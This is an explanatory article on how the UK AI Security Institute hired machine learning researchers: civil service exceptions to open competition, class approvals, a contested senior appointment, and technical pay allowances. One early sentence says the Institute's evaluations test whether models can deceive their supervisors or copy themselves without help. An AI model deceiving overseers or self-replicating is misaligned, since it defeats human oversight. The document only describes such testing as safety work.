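# How the UK AI Security Institute recruited machine learning researchers into government

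## What the Institute is and why hiring was its first problem

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. Its staff test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, for dangerous capabilities and advise ministers on what they find. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). At the time, DSIT employed only one researcher with experience of such models. By mid-2026, AISI said it had more than 100 technical staff. It had to recruit machine learning researchers, whom AI companies were also trying to hire, into a civil service with fixed ways of advertising jobs, choosing between candidates and setting pay.

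Much of the Institute's work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. They check whether a model can help an attacker carry out a cyber-attack or make a chemical weapon, and whether it can deceive the people supervising it or copy itself without their help. Companies let the Institute test their models before release under voluntary agreements. In October 2026 the models under test included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The results go to policymakers in the UK and allied governments. At the end of November 2026 the Institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks, and he asked it to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Institute is not a regulator. Under its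 founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it does not set the rules for AI companies or decide whether they may release a model.

Most of government can rely on officials who read research and take advice on it, but evaluations need more than that, because in 2023 there was no settled set of tests to run. Developers carried out most evaluations of the most advanced systems themselves, to no common standard, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted that nobody outside could verify the results. Designing a test and working out how far to trust it were therefore research. The founding paper mentions an "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. It takes someone who has worked on such models to tell whether one failed a hacking test because it lacks the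 skill or because the tester asked in the wrong way, supplied poor tools, or skipped the extra training (fine-tuning) that would have brought the skill out.

The government bought in some of this expertise through the 2023 taskforce's partnerships with organisations including ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models for catastrophic risks, and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. But some evaluations touch on national security and draw on secrets that only governments hold. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) also argued in its first progress report that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". And a department with no researchers of its own would have had trouble judging its partners' work.

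### From taskforce to institute

The Taskforce began as a broad government programme rather than a research team. Ministers announced it in March 2023, in an update of the government's foreign and security policy, and on 24 April the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave it an initial £100 million. It was called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after AI systems that are trained on huge volumes of data and can be adapted to many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for infrastructure and public service procurement, and the first pilots in public services would follow within six months. The plan covered safety, "sovereign" national capability and wide adoption of AI across the economy. Such a programme needs procurement staff and project managers at least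 as much as it needs people who can analyse how a model works.

The emphasis changed when the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair on 18 June 2023. Hogarth was a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research as a key focus for the months before the first global summit on AI safety, which the UK was hosting that autumn. The summit opened on 1 November, 136 days after the announcement, so the Taskforce needed researchers well before then if it wanted research to show there.

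The body was renamed three times after its purpose changed. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023. In November, at the time of the summit, the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The research team formed the core of the new Institute, while the rest of the original mission (finding uses for AI in the public sector and building up national capability) stayed in DSIT as policy work. The Institute took its present name on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then Technology Secretary, explained in a letter to the Commons science committee that "security" better described a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and that the Institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

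The Institute remained part of DSIT until July 2026, when Burnham, newly in office, broke up the ministry. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the Institute moves to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The same reorganisation created an "AI Taskforce", which is separate from both the 2023 Taskforce and the Institute. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it, and its job is to direct AI strategy and spread the use of AI in public services, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The AI Taskforce and the Institute are easy to confuse, especially because Jade Leung holds a post in each, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced.

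### One researcher among 1,500 civil servants

Hogarth wrote in the September 2023 progress report that when he arrived, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, one of whom was a frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience in the field. Donelan had recruited that researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who paused his PhD to join the department in April, two months before Hogarth arrived. Before Rajkumar joined, the department may well have had no frontier AI researchers.

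The count is Hogarth's own, and he gave it to show how much the team had grown in the eleven weeks since. He did not define a frontier AI researcher, so the count may have left out officials with other technical training. It also covers only one ministry, so it excludes the data science team at 10 Downing Street that the Taskforce relied on for its computing infrastructure. But even if the true figure was several times higher, it was far too low for a body that meant to examine models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, which had all promised it access by then. That May, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said that nobody in government could get a technology this complicated right. Hogarth quoted the remark and said that this had to change.

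### How an ordinary civil service hire works

A civil service manager filling a post first sets its grade. The grades run from administrative assistant to Grade 6, with the senior civil service above them. Each grade has a pay range, which each department sets for itself below the senior level. The National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023), a report by Parliament's independent spending watchdog, gives the range for a higher executive officer at the tax authority as £34,404 to £36,985. Within that range, a manager could offer an outstanding candidate at most about £2,600 more than the minimum.

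The department then advertises the job. Most departments use the Government Recruitment Service, a Cabinet Office unit that runs a single application portal, online tests and pre-recorded interviews. Assessors score candidates against the criteria in the advert and offer the job to the best. This is fair and open competition, the legal default for civil service jobs, and an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces it. Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?* reports that one fault the Commission listed when it audited departments was not assessing candidates against the advertised criteria. After the offer, the recruit goes through basic checks, including one for a criminal record, and then security vetting if the post requires it. The recruit also has to work out a notice period with their old employer before starting.

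The National Audit Office asked the 16 main departments how long they took to hire someone. The average was 100 calendar days from the advert to the end of the basic checks, ranging from 84 at the fastest department to 122 at the slowest. Vetting added an average of 59 days for a Security Check, the middle of the three main levels, and 171 days for Developed Vetting, the highest, although only five departments could supply comparable data. In the summer of 2023, officials told ministers that the Government Recruitment Service was at significant risk of failing by October without help. The Cabinet Office had decided the year before to cut the service's staff by 40%, but demand for its services had not fallen as expected.

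Hiring later appears to have been faster. *Civil Servants* (Gould, 2024), a Cabinet Office reply to a parliamentary question, gives a median time to hire of between 25 and 69 days, depending on the department, for campaigns that finished between April and June 2024. These medians are only loosely comparable with the watchdog's average of 100 days, because a few very slow campaigns raise an average but barely change a median. The 100-day average is the closer guide to the months when the Taskforce was first hiring.

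### Pay, speed and competition

For the Taskforce this procedure raised three obstacles: pay, speed and the rival offers of AI companies.

Pay was a problem because the civil service sets a salary range for each grade before anyone applies, while an AI company can raise its offer to attract a particular researcher. The ranges had also been losing value. The median salary at Grade 6, the highest grade below the senior civil service, fell by almost £7,000 in real terms between 2013 and 2022, to £67,700.

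If DSIT had advertised a research post on the day it announced Hogarth's appointment and then moved at the average pace, the basic checks would have ended on 26 September. With an average Security Check after that, the recruit could have started on 24 November, three weeks after the summit closed. This estimate is rough, because vetting may overlap with other steps and not every post needs that level of clearance. It also leaves out the notice period and the time it takes to write the job description and get the post approved. Good candidates also go elsewhere while they wait. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee (2024), which examines government spending for the House of Commons, raised this risk for ordinary civil servants when she opened a hearing on the watchdog's findings.

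Hogarth called the researchers the Frontier AI Taskforce wanted "some of the hardest people to hire in the world", given the attention and money going into AI that year. Companies could offer them higher salaries, as well as the computing power and direct access to the latest models that their research required. The Taskforce therefore made it a core goal to give its staff the same resources for safety work that they would find at a leading company. Slow hiring made the lower pay a bigger obstacle, because a candidate who already had a company's offer had little reason to wait five months for a smaller one.

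### A start-up under the same rules

Hogarth responded by calling the Taskforce "a start-up inside government" and promising to hire at start-up speed. Formally, the phrase changed very little. The Taskforce was functionally part of DSIT, and the progress report says it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The report lists the controls. DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior official, was the accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for the department's use of public money. DSIT's ministers were also accountable to Parliament. The Taskforce's spending was included in the department's annual report and accounts, and was subject to the same Treasury controls as any other departmental spending. All appointments had to comply with DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest. When an appointment ended, the standard business appointment rules governed which outside jobs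 the person could take after leaving government.

The Taskforce differed in that Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The announcement of his appointment also promised the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit behind the UK's COVID-19 vaccination programme. It did not specify which decisions ministers had delegated, or whether these included hiring. Backing from Downing Street can speed up a request, but it does not exempt a department from employment law.

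The controls listed in the progress report deal mostly with money. Two concern staff, and they cover conflicts of interest and what people do after they leave. The list omits fair and open competition and the civil service pay ranges, the rules that most directly hindered the Taskforce's hiring. The law allows exceptions to open competition, and departments have some ways to pay specialists more. The Taskforce could therefore have followed every control it named and still recruited in ways that most of Whitehall did not. The list leaves open how far the Taskforce played by the same rules in hiring.

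## Appointing people without an open competition

The Institute has hired technical staff through exceptions, which are lawful appointments made without fair and open competition. Any department can use exceptions, and it can approve them itself for most jobs, but the Institute's researchers earned too much for that. So in 2024 the Institute and the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, began testing a way to approve several posts at once, before anyone knew who would fill them.

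### Merit, fairness and openness

Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Act leaves the definitions to the Civil Service Commission, which sets them out in its *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018). Merit means that the job goes to the best available person, judged against the department's published criteria. Fair means that assessors are unbiased and apply the same objective process to every candidate. Open means that the department advertises the job publicly, explains the work and the selection process, and lets anyone apply. An appointment must meet all three conditions to be lawful.

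A panel of at least two people runs the competition, chaired by a civil servant or, for very senior jobs, an independent Commissioner. The chair approves the criteria, pay and timetable before the advert appears. The panel then ranks the candidates who could do the job, and the department offers the job to the top candidate. If that person turns it down, the department can go to the next in order or close the competition, but it cannot pass over a higher-ranked candidate for one it prefers. The department needs the Commission's approval to offer more than 20% above the advertised salary. Applicants who think the department broke these rules can complain to the department, and then to the Commission.

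The Principles set no minimum advertising period and do not require an interview. A department can also recruit on a rolling basis, filling posts as applications come in. Under the Civil Service Commission's *FAQs and Guidance* (2021), it must then take applicants in batches by date, appoint in order of merit within each batch, and give notice before it closes the campaign. It cannot announce that it will stop once enough people have applied.

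### What an exception permits

Under section 12 of the Act, the Commission can lift the requirement for a competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the civil service could not otherwise take part in a government employment initiative. Kate Owen, writing as the Commission's interim chief executive in the article *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, cites support for veterans and care leavers as examples of such initiatives. The Institute's exceptions rest on the needs of the civil service.

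The Principles contain ten numbered exceptions, and these are the ones that bear on the Institute:

- Exception 1, temporary appointments: a department may appoint someone for up to two years where the need is so urgent, or the role so short, that a full competition would be impracticable or disproportionate.
- Exception 3, secondments: a department may bring someone in from outside the civil service for up to two years while they remain employed elsewhere.
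- Exception 4, highly specialist skills: a department may appoint someone for up to two years if their skills are not readily available in the civil service and an open competition is unlikely to find suitable people in time.

Exception 4 seems well suited to frontier AI researchers, but departments rarely use it. In its annual report for 2024–25, the Civil Service Commission (2025) counted 461 requests that needed its approval, and only five cited Exception 4. The Institute made all its published appointments under Exception 1. Both exceptions have the same maximum term, so the choice makes little difference to the person appointed, but it changes what the department has to show. For a temporary appointment under Exception 1, the department has to show that the need is urgent or the role is short, but not that the person has unusual skills.

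The published lists of exceptions overstate how often departments avoid competition, at least for secondments. The Civil Service Commission records every secondment as an exception, even if the department found the person through an open and merit-based competition (*Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2*, 2026). Legally, a competition that offers only a secondment is not open to all, because applicants must already have a job and an employer willing to release them.

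The Institute has also offered secondment as a way round the nationality restrictions on civil service jobs. In a 2024 advert, the Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, told applicants who did not meet the nationality requirements to apply anyway, saying it might be able to second them from their current employer or a third party.

### When the Commission must approve first

Departments approve most exceptions themselves, and the Commission audits a sample afterwards. It has to approve an exception in advance if:

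- the post is at pay band 2 (PB2), the director grade of the senior civil service, or above, or if it pays at least the PB2 minimum at any grade;
- the department wants to extend or change a fixed-term appointment that the Commission approved at that level;
- the same person has had another exception in the previous 12 months, unless they are a returning civil servant;
- the appointment will last more than two years in total.

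The PB2 minimum was £88,000 in March 2018 and £93,000 in January 2021, and Owen put it at £97,000 in 2024. The Commission uses the full-time equivalent salary for part-time staff, and it doesn't matter which employer pays a secondee.

The 2024 advert, for a senior research scientist, offered £105,000 to £135,000, of which £54,710 was base salary and the rest was an allowance for technical staff. DSIT could have made the appointment on its own authority if only the base salary counted towards this threshold, but it would have needed the Commission's approval if the total counted, because even the bottom of the range was £8,000 over the limit.

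The allowance very probably counts towards the threshold, although the wording of the Principles does not settle the question. The threshold refers to "salary", and a separate rule about adverts lists salary, bonus and allowances as different parts of total remuneration, which suggests that an allowance is not salary. However, the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, a list for April to September 2025, includes research engineers and software engineers at the Institute, all marked PB2. A footnote explains that the mark can refer to a person's pay as well as to the grade of the post. A software engineer is very unlikely to hold a director's grade, and DSIT's *Response* to a freedom of information request about the summer of 2024 put technical staff at the Institute at Grade 7, three grades below director. The engineers are therefore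 almost certainly on the list because of their pay. On a base salary like the one in the advert, they could not have reached the threshold without the allowance.

If these appointments needed the Commission's approval, DSIT would ordinarily have had to write a business case for each researcher and wait for an answer. That would have added another step to a process that was already too slow for the people DSIT wanted to hire.

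### Approving posts before people

The main account of how the Institute appointed people without an open competition is the Civil Service Commission's article *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (21 January 2026). The Institute approached the Commission in 2024. It wanted to hire some of the most sought-after people in their field, who had firm expectations about how an employer would treat them. According to the Commission, they were used to starting work about a week after applying, which was the norm among the companies competing for them. The Commission does not say how long the Institute took.

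DSIT then argued in a business case that the team had to be set up and working quickly to meet an urgent strategic goal, and that its roles needed highly specialised AI and technical skills that could not be found across government. To reduce the risk of choosing badly without a competition, the Institute introduced several rounds of technical and behavioural interviews.

The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals". Normally a department chooses a person and then asks for permission to appoint them. With a class approval, the Commission agrees in advance to a set number of appointments of one kind, and the department fills them without asking each time. A bulk approval, by contrast, covers a group of people the department has already named. The conditions for the Institute covered the type of role and how it recruited, including the interviews, and the Commission closely monitored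 whether it met them.

The pilot began with a small number of posts. After the Institute reported regularly and improved its processes, the Commission raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make in this way. The Commission calls this approach "earned autonomy" and has since extended it to other organisations. It issued ten class approvals across government in 2024–25. One was for digital specialists on secondment to the Cabinet Office, in posts from Grade 7 to deputy director with salaries at PB2 level. These posts presented the same problem as the Institute's engineering posts, because the pay was unusually high for the grade.

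The article is a regulator's report on its own success, and it closes with praise from Owen and Jade Leung, the Institute's chief technology adviser. Owen writes that the Commission helped "not by lowering standards" but by applying the Principles with judgement. That may well be right, but readers can't check it, because the article doesn't give the size of the original allowance or of the increase, or compare the time taken before and after. It also dates the Institute's approach to 2024, so the Taskforce had to make its first hires in 2023 without a class approval.

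### One post, and fourteen others

The appointment of the Institute's Head of Testing, which is on the Commission's list for April to September 2025, shows how a class approval works for a single job. DSIT had already made its business case for the whole group of posts, so it did not need the Commission's permission for this one. The conditions required the Institute to interview the candidate on both technical skills and behaviour. It then appointed the candidate temporarily, for 24 months, under Exception 1, and the Commission recorded DSIT's notification on 4 April 2025. The published list includes the post, the exception, the length of the term and the appointee's name, but no start date. If the term ran from the notification, it will end in April 2027.

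DSIT, or whichever department then employs the Head of Testing, would need the Commission's approval to extend the appointment beyond two years. Exception 10 lets departments make some temporary staff permanent, but for people hired under Exception 1 it applies only to the most junior grades. The Head of Testing also cannot apply for jobs advertised only within the civil service, because people appointed under Exceptions 1 to 4 do not count as internal candidates. The ordinary way to get a permanent job would be to win an open competition, possibly for the post they already hold.

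The Civil Service Commission lists 15 Institute posts, each for 24 months under Exception 1. Seven are in research or data science, including the Head of Alignment, two research engineers and a senior research scientist. Five are in software engineering or information security, and the other three are the Head of Testing, a technical engagement lead and a technical programme manager. The list's 18 other entries, from the Department for Education, the Foreign Office, the competition regulator and a separate DSIT programme, are all secondments. The Institute was therefore the only body on the list to use a class approval for temporary appointments, and the warning that secondments inflate the figures does not apply to its posts.

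The Institute used exceptions at least 15 times over these months. The list omits people whose names the Commission withheld for confidentiality, people paid below the threshold, and appointments that the Commission approved individually. It also runs slightly past its stated period, since six of the 15 notifications are dated 24 October.

### How unusual this was

In 2024–25, departments appointed 60,544 people, and 4,498 appointments, or about 7%, were by exception (Civil Service Commission, 2025). Nearly all of these were below the PB2 threshold. The Commission considered only 49 requests that year, from the whole civil service, for temporary appointments at or above the threshold. The Institute's 15 such posts in about seven months are not directly comparable with that figure, because appointments under a class approval do not generate separate requests, but they still make the Institute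 a heavy user of exceptions at this level of pay.

The Commission rarely refuses a request. In 2024–25 it received 126 requests to make new appointments at or above the threshold, approving 114 as submitted and the other 12 in part. This may be partly because departments consult it first and drop weak cases, but the figures suggest that the main burden of individual approval for the Institute was time and paperwork rather than the risk of refusal. Demand has stayed about the same since. The Civil Service Commission's *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (2025) records 442 cases for January to November 2025, compared with 453 in the same months of 2024.

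DSIT was using exceptions for the Institute before they appeared in the published lists. In its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request that August, DSIT reported making 13 exceptions in July and three in August. It called this typical for the department and said many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for the Institute, whose skills were "not currently available to the Civil Service". It did not say how many. Of the 16 appointments, six were at Grade 7 and only one was in the senior civil service.

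### "Not fair and open"

The Institute was open about appointing people this way. Its 2024 advert for a senior research scientist lists the contract type as "Temporary (not fair and open)", with loan or secondment as alternatives. The Institute advertised the job publicly and took applications until 28 August, though the label might suggest to an outsider that someone had already been chosen. Candidates sent in a CV and a statement, and those who got through faced tests and interviews. The Institute had also advertised publicly in January 2024, when WiredGov carried its notice for people to lead work on cyber misuse, loss of control and safeguards, with applications through Civil Service Jobs, the government's recruitment site.

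The exception mostly gave the Institute freedom over timing and order. It could look at applications as they arrived instead of ranking a whole field. It reserved the right to close the advert at two weeks' notice once it had enough applicants, a condition the Commission's guidance does not allow a department to state in an open competition. Candidates could expect "some or all" of the listed stages, and the Institute might give someone with more experience a more senior role than the one advertised. This suits an employer that has to make an offer before a company does. Applicants lost some protection, because no rule obliged the Institute to appoint them in order of merit, and the Commission hears complaints only about open competitions and some senior internal ones.

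The Civil Service Commission's list for April to September 2025 and its article of January 2026 both suggest that the Institute was filling better-paid technical posts in 2025 through temporary appointments under a class approval. They cover only exceptions, so they don't show how many other posts it filled through open competition. The Commission has since published a further list, for October 2025 to March 2026. The rules have barely changed. *Exceptions*, a Commission guidance page last updated in August 2026, has the same ten exceptions and PB2 threshold.

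The Commission granted the allowance to DSIT, but responsibility for the Institute is now passing to the Cabinet Office. In its 2024–25 recruitment audits, the Commission rated DSIT "fair" and the Cabinet Office "needs improvement", the next rating down. Those ratings cover whole departments and are weak evidence about the Institute's own hiring, but they may affect how much freedom the Commission is willing to give the Cabinet Office.

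### Whether the reasons hold up

DSIT's business case rested on urgency and on skills that government lacked. These reasons justified skipping an open competition only if one would have been too slow or would have failed to find the right people.

Urgency was a good reason to appoint people without an open competition in 2023. At the average pace of civil service hiring, a researcher whose job was advertised in June would have started after the November summit. Urgency was a weaker reason by April 2025, when DSIT reported the appointment of the Head of Testing. The Institute had been a permanent body for 17 months by then, and testing models is the core of its work, so the job was unlikely to be short-lived. Urgency was therefore the only remaining justification for using Exception 1, and an organisation in a fast-moving field can always claim to be in a hurry. The Civil Service Commission's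 *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) recommended that temporary appointments last only as long as a full competition is impossible or impracticable, and criticised some departments for taking the full two years without explaining why. All 15 of the Institute's listed posts were for the full two years. Longer contracts help attract candidates, since few people would leave a company job for a six-month contract, but that doesn't make the appointments urgent.

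The claim that government lacked the necessary skills is convincing for researchers, since DSIT had one frontier AI researcher in 2023. It is harder to accept for software engineers, a chief information security officer or a technical programme manager, because many departments employ people in similar jobs. The Institute may have needed people who had done this work alongside AI researchers, in which case far fewer people would have qualified. But a shortage inside government only justifies recruiting from outside, which can be done through an open competition.

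The case for appointing by exception therefore depends mostly on the premise that open competition was too slow, but the rules are less restrictive than they first appear. DSIT could have advertised for a short period, replaced the standard online tests with a coding exercise and appointed in frequent batches. But it could not have made an offer to a strong candidate on the day of the final interview while others in the same batch were still waiting. Even two or three weeks might be too long for someone who already has an offer from a company. Appointing by exception removes that wait, but DSIT still has to carry out background checks after making the offer, and recruits still have to work out their notice periods.

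Low civil service pay does not by itself justify an exception to open competition, because a department with permission to pay more can advertise the higher salary openly. In its 2024 review, the Commission found that some departments had justified exceptions by citing their budgets or limits on staff numbers, reasons it considered unlikely to be relevant. The Commission did approve of one department's decision to second a systems engineer because the department could not match industry salaries. In a secondment, though, the outside employer can keep paying the person's normal wage.

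Overall, the case for appointing people without an open competition is strong for researchers hired in the Institute's first year or so. It is much weaker for engineers and managers hired in 2025, and would need reasons specific to the post.

### The Middleton appointment

In July 2024, shortly after Labour won the general election, DSIT used the same exception to appoint Emily Middleton as a director general, one grade above director, to work on the design of a new digital centre. Her employer, Public Digital, had seconded her to the Labour Party. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a request for its correspondence with the Commission shows that the department had applied under Exception 4, for highly specialist skills. The Commission instead approved the appointment under Exception 1, because the role was temporary, for up to two years.

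Middleton's appointment was one of several that people questioned that summer. *Appointments row* (Brecknell, 2024) describes accusations of "cronyism" over a handful of senior officials with links to Labour. DSIT's table of exceptions for those weeks lists Middleton first and technical staff for the Institute a few lines below.

Her appointment differed little in law from the Institute's later ones. Both kinds were temporary and used Exception 1, with the Commission's approval. A political background makes no legal difference either, because people who have worked for a party or given money to one can become civil servants, and the Civil Service Code requires all civil servants to be impartial, however they were appointed.

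The clearest difference is when the candidate was identified. For a class approval, the Commission and the department agree the kind of job and the method of assessment before they know who will be appointed. The Institute also advertised at least some of its posts, so people with no connection to it could apply. In Middleton's case, DSIT asked for permission to appoint her specifically and enclosed her CV. She may well have been the best person available, but when a department starts with a named candidate, there is no ranking of rival candidates to show this, so people who suspect favouritism have little to reassure them.

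A reasonable test of patronage is therefore how the department found the person, and whether a better-qualified stranger could have got the job. A technical post that the Institute filled from a public advert would normally pass, but one that it offered privately to someone's former colleague might not, even with a class approval and several rounds of interviews. Such an offer is a real possibility because the field is small enough for assessors to know many of the candidates personally.

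The Commission responded to the dispute with two reviews. On 30 August 2024, the day DSIT answered the requests about its exceptions, the Civil Service Commission (2024) asked heads of departments for details of every exception they had approved on their own authority in July and August. It cited the public interest in recent appointments and the importance of trust in them. Its audit committee separately examined how the Commission handled the senior cases that came to it for approval.

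The 70 organisations covered by the first inquiry had made 550 such appointments, about half the number expected from earlier years. The Civil Service Commission was "largely satisfied" with their processes and found two minor breaches, both over record-keeping at the Foreign Office. It also found cases in which a department had not properly explained why it could not run a competition or why it had chosen that person. Departments may have hired less around the election, so the low total is not strong evidence of restraint.

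Neither review settles whether Middleton's appointment was justified. The inquiry into departments excluded it because her grade required the Commission's own approval, and that inquiry did not reopen individual decisions anyway. The audit committee's review did cover approvals at her level. According to Brecknell, it found that the Commission's processes were appropriate and that staff had followed them. But the Commission was checking its own work, and a finding about procedure does not show whether the department had good reasons for choosing her.

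The changes that followed were more useful to outsiders. Since October 2024 the Civil Service Commission has published a monthly, rather than yearly, list of the exceptions it approves at or above the PB2 threshold. It also told departments to record how they found each person, why a competition was not possible and what they would do when the term ended. The Commission's *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026) reports that 52% of organisations had fully carried out its recommendations by March 2026 and the rest had done so in part. They had made least progress on full approval forms, which are supposed to cover conflicts of interest and the reasons for not holding a competition. About a third had not yet completely adopted them.

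## Paying above civil service scales

To compete on salary, the Institute pays each technical recruit an ordinary civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which roughly doubles the pay of some staff. In September 2026 it was advertising combined packages of £65,000 to £145,000. An exception also lets the Institute appoint a researcher without a competition, but it does not change what the job pays.

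### Why an allowance

Civil service base pay is tied to grade. If DSIT had raised base salaries only for machine learning researchers, it would have put them outside the pay range for their grade, unless it raised the range for everyone at that grade. An allowance is attached to a particular job, so a department can pay it to one group without changing the grade's pay range.

Departments routinely pay allowances. Staff in DSIT's ministerial private offices can receive allowances of up to 18% of their base salary, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Murray, 2026, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). The Institute's allowance is much larger, at between 63% and 101% of base salary in the September 2026 adverts, depending on the level.

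The allowance is part of a person's salary, paid with the rest of their pay, and they can spend it as they like, according to the Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The employer makes pension contributions on base salary but not on the allowance.

The allowance also gives the Institute room to adjust an offer, because it can vary by £10,000 within every level except the highest. Each level has a single base salary, and the Institute told applicants for its *Research Scientist, AISI* post in April 2026 that new entrants normally start at the bottom of the pay band.

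### The advertised levels

The AI Security Institute set out five levels of pay in a 2025 advert, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, and again in September 2026 in *Misuse Red Team*. The totals are identical, but the split between base pay and allowance has changed.

| Level | Total package | Base, 2025 | Allowance, 2025 | Base, September 2026 | Allowance, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
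| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £35,720 | £29,280–39,280 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £42,495 | £42,505–52,505 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £55,805 | £49,195–59,195 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £68,770 | £56,230–66,230 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The AI Security Institute raised its base salaries by 8% to 12% in the spring of 2026. The April research scientist advert still had the old figures, and the *Software Engineer* advert had the new ones by June. The Institute cut each allowance by the amount it added to the base, so the total advertised cash pay did not change.

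Pay at Levels 5 to 6 has not changed since 2024, so it has fallen behind inflation. That year, the AI Safety Institute offered a senior research scientist £105,000 to £135,000, the same as the bottom of Level 5 and the top of Level 6 today. If prices had risen only at the Bank of England's 2% target between August 2024, when that advert closed, and September 2026, a £105,000 salary would have needed to rise to about £109,400 to keep its value. Inflation was above the target for most of that time, so the real loss was larger.

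Civil servants on ordinary pay did better on average. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2025 to 2026* let departments raise their total pay costs by up to 3.25%, plus 0.5% for specific workforce problems, and the limit for the following year was 3.5%. Rises of 3.25% and then 3.5% would have taken the top of Level 6 from £135,000 to about £144,300. The limits apply to a department's whole pay bill, so they did not guarantee anyone a rise of that size. People already at the Institute may also have received raises by moving up within a level or to the next one.

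### What the split does to the pension

On the 2025 figures, the £76,230 allowance made up about 53% of a £145,000 Level 7 package. The employer's 28.97% pension contribution applied only to the £68,770 base, so it came to about £19,900 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it had applied to the full package. The September 2026 base of £74,605 reduces the allowance to just under 49% of the package and raises the contribution to about £21,600. That contribution is still about £20,400 lower than it would be if the whole £145,000 were base salary.

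Moving pay from allowance to base therefore has some value to staff even though their cash pay has not changed. At the top of Level 6, the base has risen from £54,710 in the 2024 advert to £74,605. The package, including the employer's pension contribution, has grown from about £149,800 to £156,600, or 4.6%. Part of that growth comes from a higher contribution rate, which does not by itself increase the pension. The civil service scheme is defined benefit, meaning it promises an income related to salary and length of service, so the contribution measures the cost to the employer more than the value to the member.

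The Institute's adverts have been inconsistent about whether the employer's pension contribution is calculated on base salary or on the whole package. The April 2026 research scientist advert put the contribution at £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97% of the whole package. On the Level 4 base at the time, it would have been about £12,300. The higher figure looks like an error in the recruitment site's standard text, because the careers page and the September advert both state that the contribution applies to base salary, and the £14,771 in the 2024 advert is 27% of the base.

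The smaller pension matters more the longer someone stays. A researcher who takes a two-year post between jobs at AI companies may well prefer cash now, but for someone who hopes to stay in government for 20 years, a pension based on half their pay is a serious loss.

### Outside the DDaT framework

The Institute advertises its research and software engineering jobs as "outside of the DDaT pay framework", the civil service's pay scheme for digital, data and technology specialists. Like the Institute's own system, the framework adds an allowance to an ordinary base salary, but its allowances are far smaller.

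The civil service introduced the framework around 2020 for six hard-to-fill jobs, including software developer and data scientist. According to Civil Service World's *Government digital pay framework being revalorised meet market trends*, 35 organisations were using it by May 2024 and could add up to £10,000 a year to a specialist's pay. The government keeps the rates confidential. The Government Digital Service's *Digital, data and AI specialists* records that the government approved an updated version for all departments in March 2025, and that departments fund it by spending less on outside suppliers.

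The Home Office does publish what it pays. Its *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* lists the maximum for each grade in 2026–27, including both base salary and allowance. The Institute does not say which civil service grade matches each of its levels, so this table pairs them by base salary.

| Civil service grade | Home Office maximum | Nearest Institute level | Institute package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior executive officer | £57,400 | 4 | £85,000–95,000 |
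| Grade 7 | £80,400 | 5 | £105,000–115,000 |
| Grade 6 | £95,600 | 6 and 7 | £125,000–145,000 |

On this pairing, the Institute pays at least £24,600 more than the framework would, and £49,400 more at Level 7. The framework's allowance is even smaller in London, where base salaries are higher but maximum total pay is the same. A Grade 7 specialist starting there on £66,732 could receive an allowance of at most £13,668, while the Institute's smallest Level 5 allowance is £43,380.

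The framework's order of events is also awkward for anyone with a rival offer. At the Home Office, candidates accept a provisional job offer before they know what allowance they will get. They then have ten working days to rate themselves against six skills, and the department takes up to ten more to decide on the allowance. The Institute's candidates can see the five levels in the advert before they apply, although they don't yet know which level they will get.

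Level 3 has no equivalent in the framework, which starts at senior executive officer. Its base salary is close to that of a higher executive officer, one grade below. Other parts of government have also found ways to pay more at that lower grade. MI6's *Machine Learning Engineer* (2026) offered £63,823, only £1,177 less than the bottom of Level 3. The Institute's pay stands out more at senior levels than at junior levels.

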